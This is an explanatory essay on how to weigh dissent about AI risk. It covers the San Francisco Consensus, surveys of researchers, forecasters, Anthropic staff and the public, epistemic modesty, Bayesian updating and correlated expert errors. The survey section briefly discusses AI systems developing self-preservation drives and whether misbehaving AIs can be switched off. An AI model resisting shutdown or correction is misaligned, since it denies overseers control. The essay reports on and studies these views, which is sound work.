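# Can outsiders be right about AI risk? How to judge dissent from specialists and Silicon Valley

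## The specialists, the insiders and what they agree on

AI risk usually means the possibility that advanced AI will do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. AI scientists disagree about it to an unusual degree. In May 2023 many of the best known signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others with comparable records think the danger is close to zero. "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports estimates ranging from 99%, by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

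Credentials do not settle the matter, because people with and without them stand on both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person warning that AI will kill everyone, has no university degree and taught himself the subject. Many who dismiss such warnings, including economists, journalists and investors, have no training in AI either. A reader who trusts only qualified people still has to choose between Yampolskiy and LeCun. That reader also ignores a good part of the scepticism about AI risk, as well as Yudkowsky, who did much to start the study of it.

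### Four groups of people

This section distinguishes four groups. AI researchers study or build machine learning systems and publish about them, mostly at universities and company laboratories. AI-risk specialists mainly study the dangers of advanced AI, whatever their degree. Industry insiders build, run or fund the leading AI systems. The fourth group is everyone else, from Nobel laureates in economics to respondents in opinion polls.

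The groups overlap. An engineer who tests a company's newest model for deception and publishes the results belongs to the first three. Among organisations, the clearest example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion, and it is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it.

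A non-specialist, or outsider, is someone without the training or research record that a field normally asks of its experts, so whether someone is an outsider depends on the field. Yudkowsky is an outsider to machine learning by any ordinary standard, but he is a specialist in AI risk, having worked on little else for more than two decades. A professor of computer vision may be an authority on AI but never have read a paper on its long-term dangers. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

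A contrarian is someone who holds a factual view that most of the relevant experts reject. This is different from being an outsider, since many outsiders hold conventional views and many contrarians are professors. A correct contrarian holds a true view for good reasons. Someone who was right by luck does not count, because a lucky guess gives others no reason to listen to that person's next one.

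### The San Francisco Consensus

Industry insiders share enough beliefs that one of them has given the set a name. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, calls it the San Francisco Consensus; "Silicon Valley consensus" refers to the same thing. The fullest statement is an essay of December 2025 by Schmidt, in *The San Francisco Consensus*. It belongs to a collection on the economics of AI from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), whose other contributors include Yoshua Bengio and Nick Bostrom, both prominent voices on catastrophic risk. According to Schmidt, most of the people leading AI development accept three premises:

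- Scaling works. Ever-larger models will go on producing rapid progress.
- Time is short. Many now expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability across the board, within two to five years.
- The benefits will be without precedent, in science, in financial returns and in human progress generally.

The scaling premise rests on scaling laws, which describe the measured tendency of a model's prediction error to fall along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase its size, training data and computing power. The premise also depends on two assumptions, that the curve will continue at sizes nobody has yet tried and that lower prediction error will keep leading to the abilities people care about, such as planning or original research. A critic can accept every published scaling law and still reject either assumption.

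Schmidt's dates vary somewhat. At a conference in Paris in July 2025, described in *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* (Sadki, 2025), he spoke of a world transformed in two to six years, with three as the average, and expected superintelligence within a decade. He restated the consensus at another conference in 2026. According to The Singju Post's transcript, it centred on autonomous agents and on recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems start to improve themselves.

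In Paris, Schmidt attributed the consensus to "a group of people that I work with", all of them in San Francisco, and he took no poll. But the heads of the largest laboratories said much the same in public during 2025, in remarks that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) collects from the introduction to the Stanford volume. Sam Altman of OpenAI was confident of knowing how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought a system with all human cognitive capabilities was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated two to three years for "powerful AI". Staff surveys, discussed below, show similar views.

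Schmidt also cautioned the Paris audience that "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true." The essay says that many in Silicon Valley were far too optimistic about the social effects of the internet during the 2000s. It also acknowledges that some leading thinkers do not believe large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, offer a plausible route to AGI, that many Europeans doubt both the pace and the social benefits, and that China has focused less on AGI than on practical uses.

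None of the three premises includes an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The third comes closest, but a person can expect enormous benefits if things go well and still put the chance of disaster at one in ten. Schmidt treats the split between "doomers" and "accelerationists" over danger as the most famous example of disagreement among insiders. Reporting from inside the industry is consistent with this. In June 2026 Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has held long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading laboratories. Sun found that almost everyone expected mass job losses within a few years, and almost nobody knew what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old. Their other views varied more. Some researchers thought there was a chance that their technology would kill everyone and were building it anyway. A few influential people were indifferent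 to whether humans stay in control, or even preferred that they should not, though Sun did not think this view was common in the laboratories. These are one reporter's impressions from conversations that nobody else can check, and they don't show how many people hold each view. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders as a group have examined the danger and dismissed it.

### Speed, power, danger and policy

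"Disagreeing with the experts about AI" can therefore mean several different things, and an outsider who is a contrarian on one claim may be entirely orthodox on the next. Four claims are worth separating:

- Speed: how soon AI will match or surpass human ability.
- Power: how much such systems would change the economy, science and the balance between states.
- Danger: how likely they are to cause a catastrophe.
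- Policy: what companies and governments ought to do about it.

Someone who thinks language models are a dead end disagrees with the insiders about how fast AI will advance, but may still believe that a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous whenever it came. An accelerationist typically accepts the insiders' view of speed and power, but rejects the danger and wants no restrictions. Yudkowsky agrees that AI will become very powerful, but disagrees with most AI researchers about how close to certain disaster is. An argument that refutes one of these people may not affect the others. Proof that progress has slowed, for instance, would count against the predictions of Schmidt's colleagues but would be almost no help in judging whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

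There is some evidence that experts also treat the timing of AGI and its danger as separate questions. Field asked AI experts how far they agreed with a series of statements. Agreement that AGI "is too far away to be worth worrying about" had a correlation of 0.33 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means that views on one account for only about a tenth of the variation in views on the other. The same statement had almost no correlation (0.09) with how fast respondents wanted AGI to arrive. Respondents who believed the danger is serious were more likely to want to slow down. Experts' opinions about policy seem to be much more closely related to their opinions about danger than to their opinions about dates.

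Policy also differs from the other three because it mixes facts with values. Two people can agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5% and disagree about whether a cure for cancer is worth that risk. Expertise in machine learning gives no one special authority on that question. Someone who accepts the specialists' facts but rejects their policy is not a contrarian in the sense defined above.

### Which experts count?

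Whether a view is contrarian depends on whose views it is compared with. Luke Muehlhauser worked through this problem in *Is my view contrarian?* (2014), while running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-risk research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. He thought the long-term effects of AGI would most likely be extremely bad, and wanted to know whether this was contrarian.

The essay begins with an easier case, atheism. If the relevant experts are the scholars who specialise in arguments about God's existence, then theologians and philosophers of religion dominate the group and atheism is contrarian. If the experts are those who study the fundamental nature of the universe, atheism is the ordinary view. In the surveys Muehlhauser cites, about 73% of philosophers and over 70% of physicists did not believe in a god. Believers and atheists can therefore both accurately claim expert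 support. Muehlhauser admits that choosing the experts this way starts to look ad hoc, but suspects that this may be unavoidable.

It is similarly hard to identify the relevant experts on AI. An early survey of the hundred most-cited AI authors suggested that Muehlhauser was more pessimistic than they were. He doubted that they were the right people to ask, because he thought AI researchers knew a great deal about current methods but had usually thought little about long-term consequences. He thought it would be better to ask experts on the impact of AGI, but wrote that "there's no standard credential" for identifying them.

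Muehlhauser then raises a harder problem about the candidates for that title, among whom he includes himself. They are "scholastic experts", meaning that they know the arguments and evidence people usually bring to the question. Expertise in the stronger sense means reliably better performance on a representative task, which here would be predicting what AI does to the world. In 2014 none of the candidates had a distinctive record of doing that (the section on foresight covers whether anyone has since acquired one). People who find the danger implausible are also unlikely to make a career of it, so the views of those in the field partly reflect who joined.

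Even a well-chosen population can give unstable answers. Muehlhauser mentions two polls of physicists, taken two years apart at conferences on the foundations of quantum mechanics, that used the same question about when a useful quantum computer would exist. In the first, 42% chose 10 to 25 years and nobody chose 50 to 100. In the second, 22% chose 10 to 25 years and 21% chose 50 to 100. Physics probably did not change that much in two years, so the more likely explanation is that different people attended.

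Where an obvious and fairly trustworthy group of experts exists, Muehlhauser suggests comparing your view with theirs. Where none exists, he suggests giving up on deciding whether the view is contrarian, staying quite uncertain about it, and weighing the various kinds of evidence together. One reader objected that the label "contrarian" then adds nothing, because anyone who already knows that most philosophers of religion believe in God and most physicists do not can draw conclusions from those two facts directly. This seems right, and it suggests that opinion surveys about AI are more informative as separate facts about separate groups than as a vote.

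Holden Karnofsky, who corresponded with Muehlhauser about the essay, suggested that it is worrying if most people who have studied a question more than you, and who otherwise reason as you do, think you are wrong. He found it less worrying if the people who disagree with you have spent their lives in a clearly dysfunctional field with a bad record. This distinction doesn't settle the dispute over AI, because critics of the AI-risk specialists would describe the specialists' field that way, and some specialists would say the same of mainstream AI research.

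### What AI researchers believe

AI risk has become a specialty with its own job titles since 2014, and surveys can now group people by them. Field's survey, posted in January 2025, is the most useful here because it compares AI-risk specialists with other AI researchers on the same questions. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only ten were safety researchers, mostly from a single Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for six of the nine statements follow.

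| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
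| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The column for safety researchers deserves little weight on its own, because every average in it is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Still, the gaps between the columns are wide and help show where the groups disagree. They nearly agree that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but they disagree about whether people could simply switch such a system off.

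Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. The shares add up to 120%, so at least roughly a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, though campaigners on either side can quote just one. It is coherent, and probably common, to think that the danger deserves attention and that the people who talk about it most exaggerate it.

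Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The scaling premise of the San Francisco Consensus was therefore a minority view among these respondents, and the industry engineers rated it even lower than the academics did. The answers are at least two years old, and AI has changed so much since then that they may not reflect what researchers think now.

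Field also measured how familiar the experts were with ideas in AI safety and machine learning. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of the term. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because they help with nearly everything. It is one of the foundations of the case for AI risk. The share was 58% for scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 33% even for the "alignment problem", the problem of getting AI to pursue human values and interests. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Safety researchers were less familiar than the others with some of the more technical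 ideas in machine learning.

Field infers that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, an AI researcher's dismissal of the risk would deserve much less weight than their credentials suggest. The data give the inference some support. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

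But three things in the same paper count against a strong reading. The correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation, and familiarity with safety terms had no significant relation to whether respondents thought researchers should be concerned. People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it, and 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And when Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, their opinions barely moved, though five minutes of reading is a weak test of what real study would do. Causation could also easily run the other way, with people who are already worried choosing to read the literature.

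Pre-2025 surveys of AI researchers are now mainly of historical interest. Field cites one in which the research group AI Impacts questioned thousands of NeurIPS authors. The median respondent expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, and about 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

### What forecasters and company staff expect

The best source for more recent views on speed and power is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May 2026. The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so its "experts" come from all four groups described above. It also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments but usually no expertise in the subject.

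Under the institute's demanding definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% probability and a median year of 2047.

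The 2050 forecast assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives an unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the medians need not come from the same people. Panelists were also predicting what a majority of the panel will one day agree on, and agreement can come later than the event itself. An earlier report on the panel contained an error over that sort of framing, which the Forecasting Research Institute corrected, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

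Schmidt's two to five years looks extreme beside these numbers. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 is forecasting something more demanding than the institute's AGI, about two decades before the panel's median. If the panel's members are the relevant experts, then the industry insiders are the contrarians on speed, and an outsider who doubts their dates agrees with most experts. The insiders can reasonably answer that they see the newest systems first. Opinion has also been moving in their direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the published dates of individual forecasters, and everyone in it who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

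The panel is closer to the insiders on how powerful AI will be. The institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Experts gave a 35% chance that it will be the technology of the century, like electricity, a 24% chance that it will be the technology of a millennium, like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will compare with the rise of humans. Their average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most of both groups (57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters) expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive. The published results of this round include no estimate of extinction risk, so they are not evidence for or against the AI-risk specialists' views on danger.

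*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of what insiders think. It reports a survey from August 2026 in which Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions. A Korean digest of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), describes the samples as 1,334 employees from every department and 10,980 US adults from an online panel, weighted to match the population.

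The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today but disagreed about what it will be able to do by 2030. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff, and 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work. The researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, which gave US growth in 2030 of 17.1% a year for the median employee and 5.4% for the median adult. Even the lower figure would be unusually high by historical standards, so the public in this survey was not dismissive of AI.

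Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups have much the same theory of the labour market but different experience of what AI can do. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. That is some reason to take the staff seriously, since they may be seeing early what others will see later. But software work at an AI company may be the kind of work that AI speeds up most, in which case their experience is a poor guide to nursing or plumbing. The staff also have a financial interest in the answer.

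The size of the gap depends a little on method. Members of the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did on each question, but the researchers excluded them from the results. The staff did not have that option. Counting the undecided would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% of all adults. When the pollster repeated the survey in September with 7,613 people, the figure was 44%. Both results are still far below 91%. The questions covered capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and re-employment but, like the forecasting panel's, left out catastrophe. The most detailed published comparison of insiders and outsiders therefore doesn't cover the claim that insiders themselves disagree about.

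### What the public fears

The public expects less of AI than experts do and worries about it more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public gave AI a lower average rating for importance (7.25) than experts or superforecasters, and only 42% expected its effect on the country to be positive. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center gave Robert Wiblin a similar account in September 2025. Pew's large surveys found that AI experts were optimistic, while US adults were increasingly apprehensive. People feared that AI would weaken basic human abilities and that nobody could really control it.

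So the public disagrees with the insiders in two ways. It doubts their views on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but it expects worse results. These positions are consistent if the harms people have in mind don't require superintelligence, and most don't. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, the most common fear in every state was losing jobs to AI, which 64% shared. The next most common, at 56%, was that people would grow dependent on AI for their thinking.

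## How far to defer before weighing the argument

If most people who have studied a subject think a dissenter's claim is false, that is some evidence against it, even before you weigh the argument. Epistemic modesty is the policy of basing your degree of belief on the opinions of experts and peers rather than on your own reading of the arguments. Nearly everyone follows it to some extent. If all your neighbours put their bins out on Tuesday and you thought the collection was on Thursday, you probably have the day wrong.

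Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) takes deference about as far as it can go. It argues that on almost any question you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other person who is equally well placed to judge. Lewis, a former doctor then working on catastrophic biological risks, wrote for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities in which worry about AI is common and, he thought, so is overconfidence.

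### The case for splitting the difference

Lewis starts with two "epistemic peers", Adam and Beatrice, who are equally informed and equally good at reasoning about the question. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. They have heard all of each other's reasons and still disagree. Oliver, a bystander who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either, so he should say 60%. Over thousands of similar disputes, Oliver would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by always siding with Adam. Adam also knows that he and Beatrice are equally reliable, so he should say 60% too.

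Lewis argues that averaging the two opinions doesn't throw away evidence, even though Adam has examined the leaves and Oliver has not, because Adam's 80% already reflects what he made of them. If Adam averages and then moves back towards 80% because the leaves look so convincing, he counts that evidence twice.

Lewis admits in a footnote that plain averaging isn't quite right, and borrows an example from Hal Finney, a computer scientist. Two people each see one of two tossed coins, and both coins have landed heads. Each puts the chance of two heads at one half, so the average is also one half. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both coins are heads, because a person who had seen tails would have said zero. Averaging works when people have much the same information. A dissenter who knows something the experts don't can be right to hold a view outside the range of theirs.

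Most people who disagree with experts are not their peers, and Lewis thinks they should defer to the experts rather than compromise. He compares the layperson's judgement to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock, because the sundial adds nothing once you have read the clock. His working rule is to find the group that plausibly has the expertise and believe what it agrees on or, if it doesn't agree, to have little confidence in any answer.

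People often justify ignoring this rule by pointing out that the experts are biased or have a poor record. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" Economists may have ideological biases, but amateurs have them too and know less economics. Critics who complain that AI-risk specialists have never proved they can predict anything should expect the same question about their own predictions.

Applied to AI, the rule mostly leads to uncertainty. The relevant experts disagree so widely about the danger that a modest reader can adopt neither Yampolskiy's 99% nor LeCun's near-zero. A few months of reading wouldn't change this much because, by Lewis's reasoning, an outsider who studies the arguments and joins one camp adds only one opinion of little weight to it.

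### Common sense and the median

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before new evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule describes how the evidence should change it. An essay at Econlib (2005) points out that the rule does not specify where the first prior should come from, and that a bad one can distort every conclusion drawn from it. The essay draws on Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who thought people should start from common sense.

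The philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom Lewis cites as holding a milder view than his own, has developed a modern version of this idea. He recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls this "elite common sense". The coalition should be made up of people whose reliability almost anyone can see, for example from their achievements in science or business, because the people who impress you personally probably share your blind spots.

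The view of Beckstead's coalition is a starting point, and you may depart from it if you think its members would agree with you once they saw what you have seen. A dissenter can test this by trying to persuade such people, but merely winning an argument doesn't count. A clever creationist could probably beat an ordinary schoolchild in a debate about evolution, and the child should hardly change its mind, knowing that better-informed people could answer. Beckstead thinks his approach is weakest where people won't consider arguments carefully, and where an unconventional bet has a large upside, little downside and a quick result.

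The economist Robin Hanson gives a statistical reason to start near the middle. In *Best Case Contrarians*, he asks readers to line up everyone's opinions about some quantity, such as the chance of rain tomorrow. Averaged over many topics, he writes, accuracy is highest at the median and falls towards either end. On a particular topic, the whole crowd may be biased and someone at one extreme may be closest to the truth. But the more accurate extreme varies from topic to topic, so someone with an extreme opinion needs a specific reason to think it is right on the topic in question.

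Hanson offers no data for the pattern, but Roger Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) provides a partial test. It analyses 40 panels of experts who estimated quantities in their own fields, where the true values were known. Averaging the experts' best guesses was barely better than picking one expert at random. This counts less against Hanson than it seems to, because some guesses were wrong by several orders of magnitude, and such errors distort an average much more than a median. In an overlapping set of 49 panels, the average of the best guesses missed by about 1,470 times the true value. Pooling the experts' full ranges of uncertainty with equal weights and taking the median reduced the typical miss to 3.8 times. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced it to 2.2. The middle of expert opinion is therefore a reasonable place to start, and it is better to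 give more weight to experts with a tested record.

### From starting odds to a belief

The calculation is easiest with odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, meaning one chance of being true for every nineteen of being false. When new evidence arrives,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

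Suppose a lone denier of something that nearly all the experts believe is given odds of 1 to 19, or a 5% chance, of being right. The 5% is only an illustration, and a real estimate would draw on how often such dissenters have turned out to be right in other fields. The dissenter then presents an argument that is new to the field, and the reader can find nothing wrong with it. Since clever people can defend false claims well, the reader thinks there was an 80% chance of encountering such an argument if the dissenter's claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, which raises the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%.

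Next, an experiment produces a result that the dissenter's theory made 90% likely and the standard theory made 10% likely. That ratio of 9 brings the odds to 36 to 19, or a 65% chance that the dissenter is right. A year later, hardly any experts have changed their minds. The reader judges that this had a 50% chance of happening if the dissenter is right and a 95% chance if not, a ratio of about 0.53. The odds fall back to almost even.

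These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the reader's competence. Someone who knows the subject badly will miss the flaws in many false arguments. If such a reader would fail to find a flaw 60% of the time when the claim is false, the first ratio is only 1.33, and the same argument raises their confidence in the claim from 5% to less than 7%. Moving from 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, to 90% takes a combined ratio of 171, and a single cleverly written piece is unlikely to provide that.

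The same evidence is also easy to count twice. The ratios can be multiplied only if each piece of evidence adds something new, so a second article repeating the first argument has a ratio close to 1. The same applies to arguments the experts heard long ago. Lewis gives the example of a beginner in economics who concludes that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. In a poll he cites, 38 leading economists were about evenly split on whether it would hurt low-skilled employment. They all know the beginner's argument and have already taken it into account. Lewis suggests that anyone with a truly new argument should publish it and see whether the experts change their minds.

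### Why a hundred experts can count as three

A consensus has authority partly because many people share it. If their errors are independent, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of a hundred estimates is typically off by a tenth as much as a single estimate. But experts' errors are seldom independent, because experts have often had the same training, read the same papers and relied on the same data.

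Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out what this costs. Suppose every expert's error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The average of n opinions then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of k independent opinions has an error variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

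k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3 between experts, going from ten experts to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent opinion. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, likewise conclude that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

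Real correlations can be higher than 0.3. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures of 0.60 for staff at *Time* magazine forecasting advertising sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In the paper's model for explaining such figures, the most important factor is how strongly the pieces of information available to the experts correlate with one another. But these are mostly correlations between opinions, and two excellent forecasters will agree because they are both right. The formula needs the correlation between their errors. Cooke measured something closer to that, using where the true answer fell within each expert's stated range, and found an average correlation of 0.39. At face value, this makes a hundred experts equivalent to about two and a half independent ones.

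The effect on a reader's starting odds can be enormous. If one expert's rejection of a claim halves its odds, a hundred independent rejections would take it from even odds to about 1 in 10³⁰, which no argument could overcome. With 3.3 effective experts, the odds fall only to about 1 to 10. This is rough, since the formula concerns numerical estimates and not verdicts, but it explains why a reader can still reasonably start with a 5% or 10% chance that a near-unanimous field is wrong, rather than one in a billion.

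Experts' reliance on a shared source doesn't make a dissenter more reliable. Three well-informed opinions still outweigh one badly informed one, and the shared source may be excellent, as when every doctor relies on the same large clinical trial. Dissenters can also share a source. If a hundred commentators got the idea that AI is a bubble, or that it will kill everyone, from the same two essays, their agreement should count for less than that of a hundred people who reached the view independently.

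### Who chooses the experts?

The most damaging objection to strong modesty is that you need some understanding of a subject to know whom to defer to. Lewis debated this at a conference in 2018 with Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist discussion site LessWrong. Habryka accepted much of the theory but thought that people who applied it naively would go wrong. Lewis conceded that strong modesty leaves plenty of room to "gerrymander" the expert class to get the answer you want, but he still thought that deferring could work better than relying on your own judgment.

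Lewis illustrates the difficulty with someone in the early 1940s who asked whether a vastly more powerful explosive was coming. That person would probably have heard "no" from experts on explosives and "yes" from the physicists of the Manhattan Project. Lewis suggests checking whether the two groups had talked and, if so, who persuaded whom, or whether a third party with access to both had taken a side. The American and German governments, for instance, acted as if the physicists were right. Similarly, the views of AI researchers who changed their minds after seriously studying the other side's case are more informative than the views of those who never studied it.

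He also considers dividing a claim into parts and deferring on each to the people who know that part. Astronomers who once dismissed space travel agreed with rocket pioneers about how much acceleration it needed, but were wrong about whether anyone could produce it, a question outside astronomy. A forecast of AI catastrophe similarly combines claims about machine learning, economics, politics and security, and no single group is an authority on all of them.

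Other critics ask why we shouldn't judge experts by their reasoning on the disputed question itself. If two doctors seem equally qualified to judge a sleeping pill until one appeals to homeopathy, it would be odd to keep treating them as equals. But a crank can use the same method to discount every mathematician who rejects the crank's proof. Whether it makes sense to discount an expert this way depends on whether the person doing so can recognise bad reasoning in the field, which that person is badly placed to check.

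In *Against Modesty's Bailey*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Yudkowsky's recollection of meeting Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became well known for predicting AGI by 2027. Aschenbrenner asked why Yudkowsky was not shifting his estimate at all towards that of the many smart people who expected AGI around 2050. Yudkowsky answered that he did not consider them his epistemic peers, and Aschenbrenner walked off in contempt. Deferring to peers could not have settled the quarrel, because they disagreed about who the peers were. Mowshowitz thinks later events proved Yudkowsky right, but it is too early to say that about the date itself. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still said 2050, though under a very demanding definition of AGI.

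Mowshowitz's general position is that other people's opinions are evidence, but that they stop adding anything once you understand both the question and why those people believe what they do. He describes modesty as a method for when you can't afford that much attention, which he says is most of the time. The remaining disagreement with Lewis is about how often people who think they have understood a question really have. For a newcomer to AI, Lewis's pessimism seems the safer assumption. (Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* argues that incentives can make whole professions fail in predictable ways; that argument belongs with the discussion of money and status.)

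### Does modesty defeat itself?

Philosophers who study knowledge are the obvious experts on how to handle disagreement, but by Lewis's own account only a minority of them accept views like his. A modest person should therefore defer to them and become less modest.

Lewis offers several replies but finds none fully satisfying. His opponents may mean only that people are entitled to stand firm, not that doing so makes them more accurate. Milder policies run into similar loops when applied to themselves. Ignoring disagreement altogether avoids these loops most easily, but it is the least believable policy, since you would leave your bins indoors even if all your neighbours had put theirs out. He ends by proposing modesty about everything except modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant.

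The exception does look arbitrary in a universal theory of rational belief. That matters less in a rule of thumb for choosing a starting point, because the rule only needs to work better than the alternatives. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Marc-Kevin Daoust defends a similarly limited position on a related problem, whether people must regard their own standards of reasoning as among the best available. Many philosophers say that people who don't are incoherent. Daoust argues that people of limited ability who work together, as on a jury, don't have to rate their own standards so highly.

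### What happens if everyone defers

Deference can make each person more accurate while making the group worse at learning. Habryka warned of information cascades, in which people copy one another until nobody is looking at the world. In a numerical example from Lewis's essay, Adam believes something at 80%, while Beatrice's own reading of the evidence gives 40%. She defers halfway and announces 60%. Charlie's own reading is also 40%, and he averages it with the two numbers he has heard to get 60%. If Beatrice had announced her original 40%, the average would have been 53%. Because she had already given Adam's opinion half the weight in her 60%, Charlie's average counts it one and a half times.

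A commenter under *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes an unpublished simulation of the same problem, in which people took turns guessing a cow's weight. Each person blended a fresh observation with the average of the earlier guesses. The more they deferred to that average, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. Individual guesses were most accurate when people gave the crowd about 78% of the weight. In groups that deferred less than that, someone who cared only about their own accuracy did best by copying the average and adding no observation of their own. The exact percentage depends on the commenter's assumptions, but individual and group accuracy do conflict.

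Lewis's solution is to keep two probabilities: your impression, which is based on your own reading of the evidence, and your all-things-considered belief, which also allows for what everyone else thinks. People should usually publish their impressions, so that others can combine them without counting anyone twice, but rely on their all-things-considered beliefs when they need to know what is true. A dissenter can then say "by my lights this is 80% likely" and consistently believe that it is probably false. Some AI forecasters keep the two separate. One commenter under *Broad Timelines* gives probabilities close to a personal, non-deferring view to avoid cascades of deference, and adds that deferring would make the median date somewhat later.

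This answers much of the objection, as long as people say which kind of number they are giving. Another commenter on Lewis's essay said they rarely saw anyone make this distinction outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Someone who hears a P(doom) of 20% should find out which kind it is before averaging it with others.

### Believing, investigating and acting

A reader can think a dissenter is probably wrong and still have good reason to look into the claim, or even to take precautions. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis writes that it may be worth acting "as if" a view the experts reject were right and studying it further, in case that turns up something important, while still deferring about what is true. Hanson makes a related point about contrarians who try to break a bad habit that everyone follows because everyone else does. When success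 would bring large gains and failure would do little harm, such attempts can be worth making even though we should expect most of them to fail.

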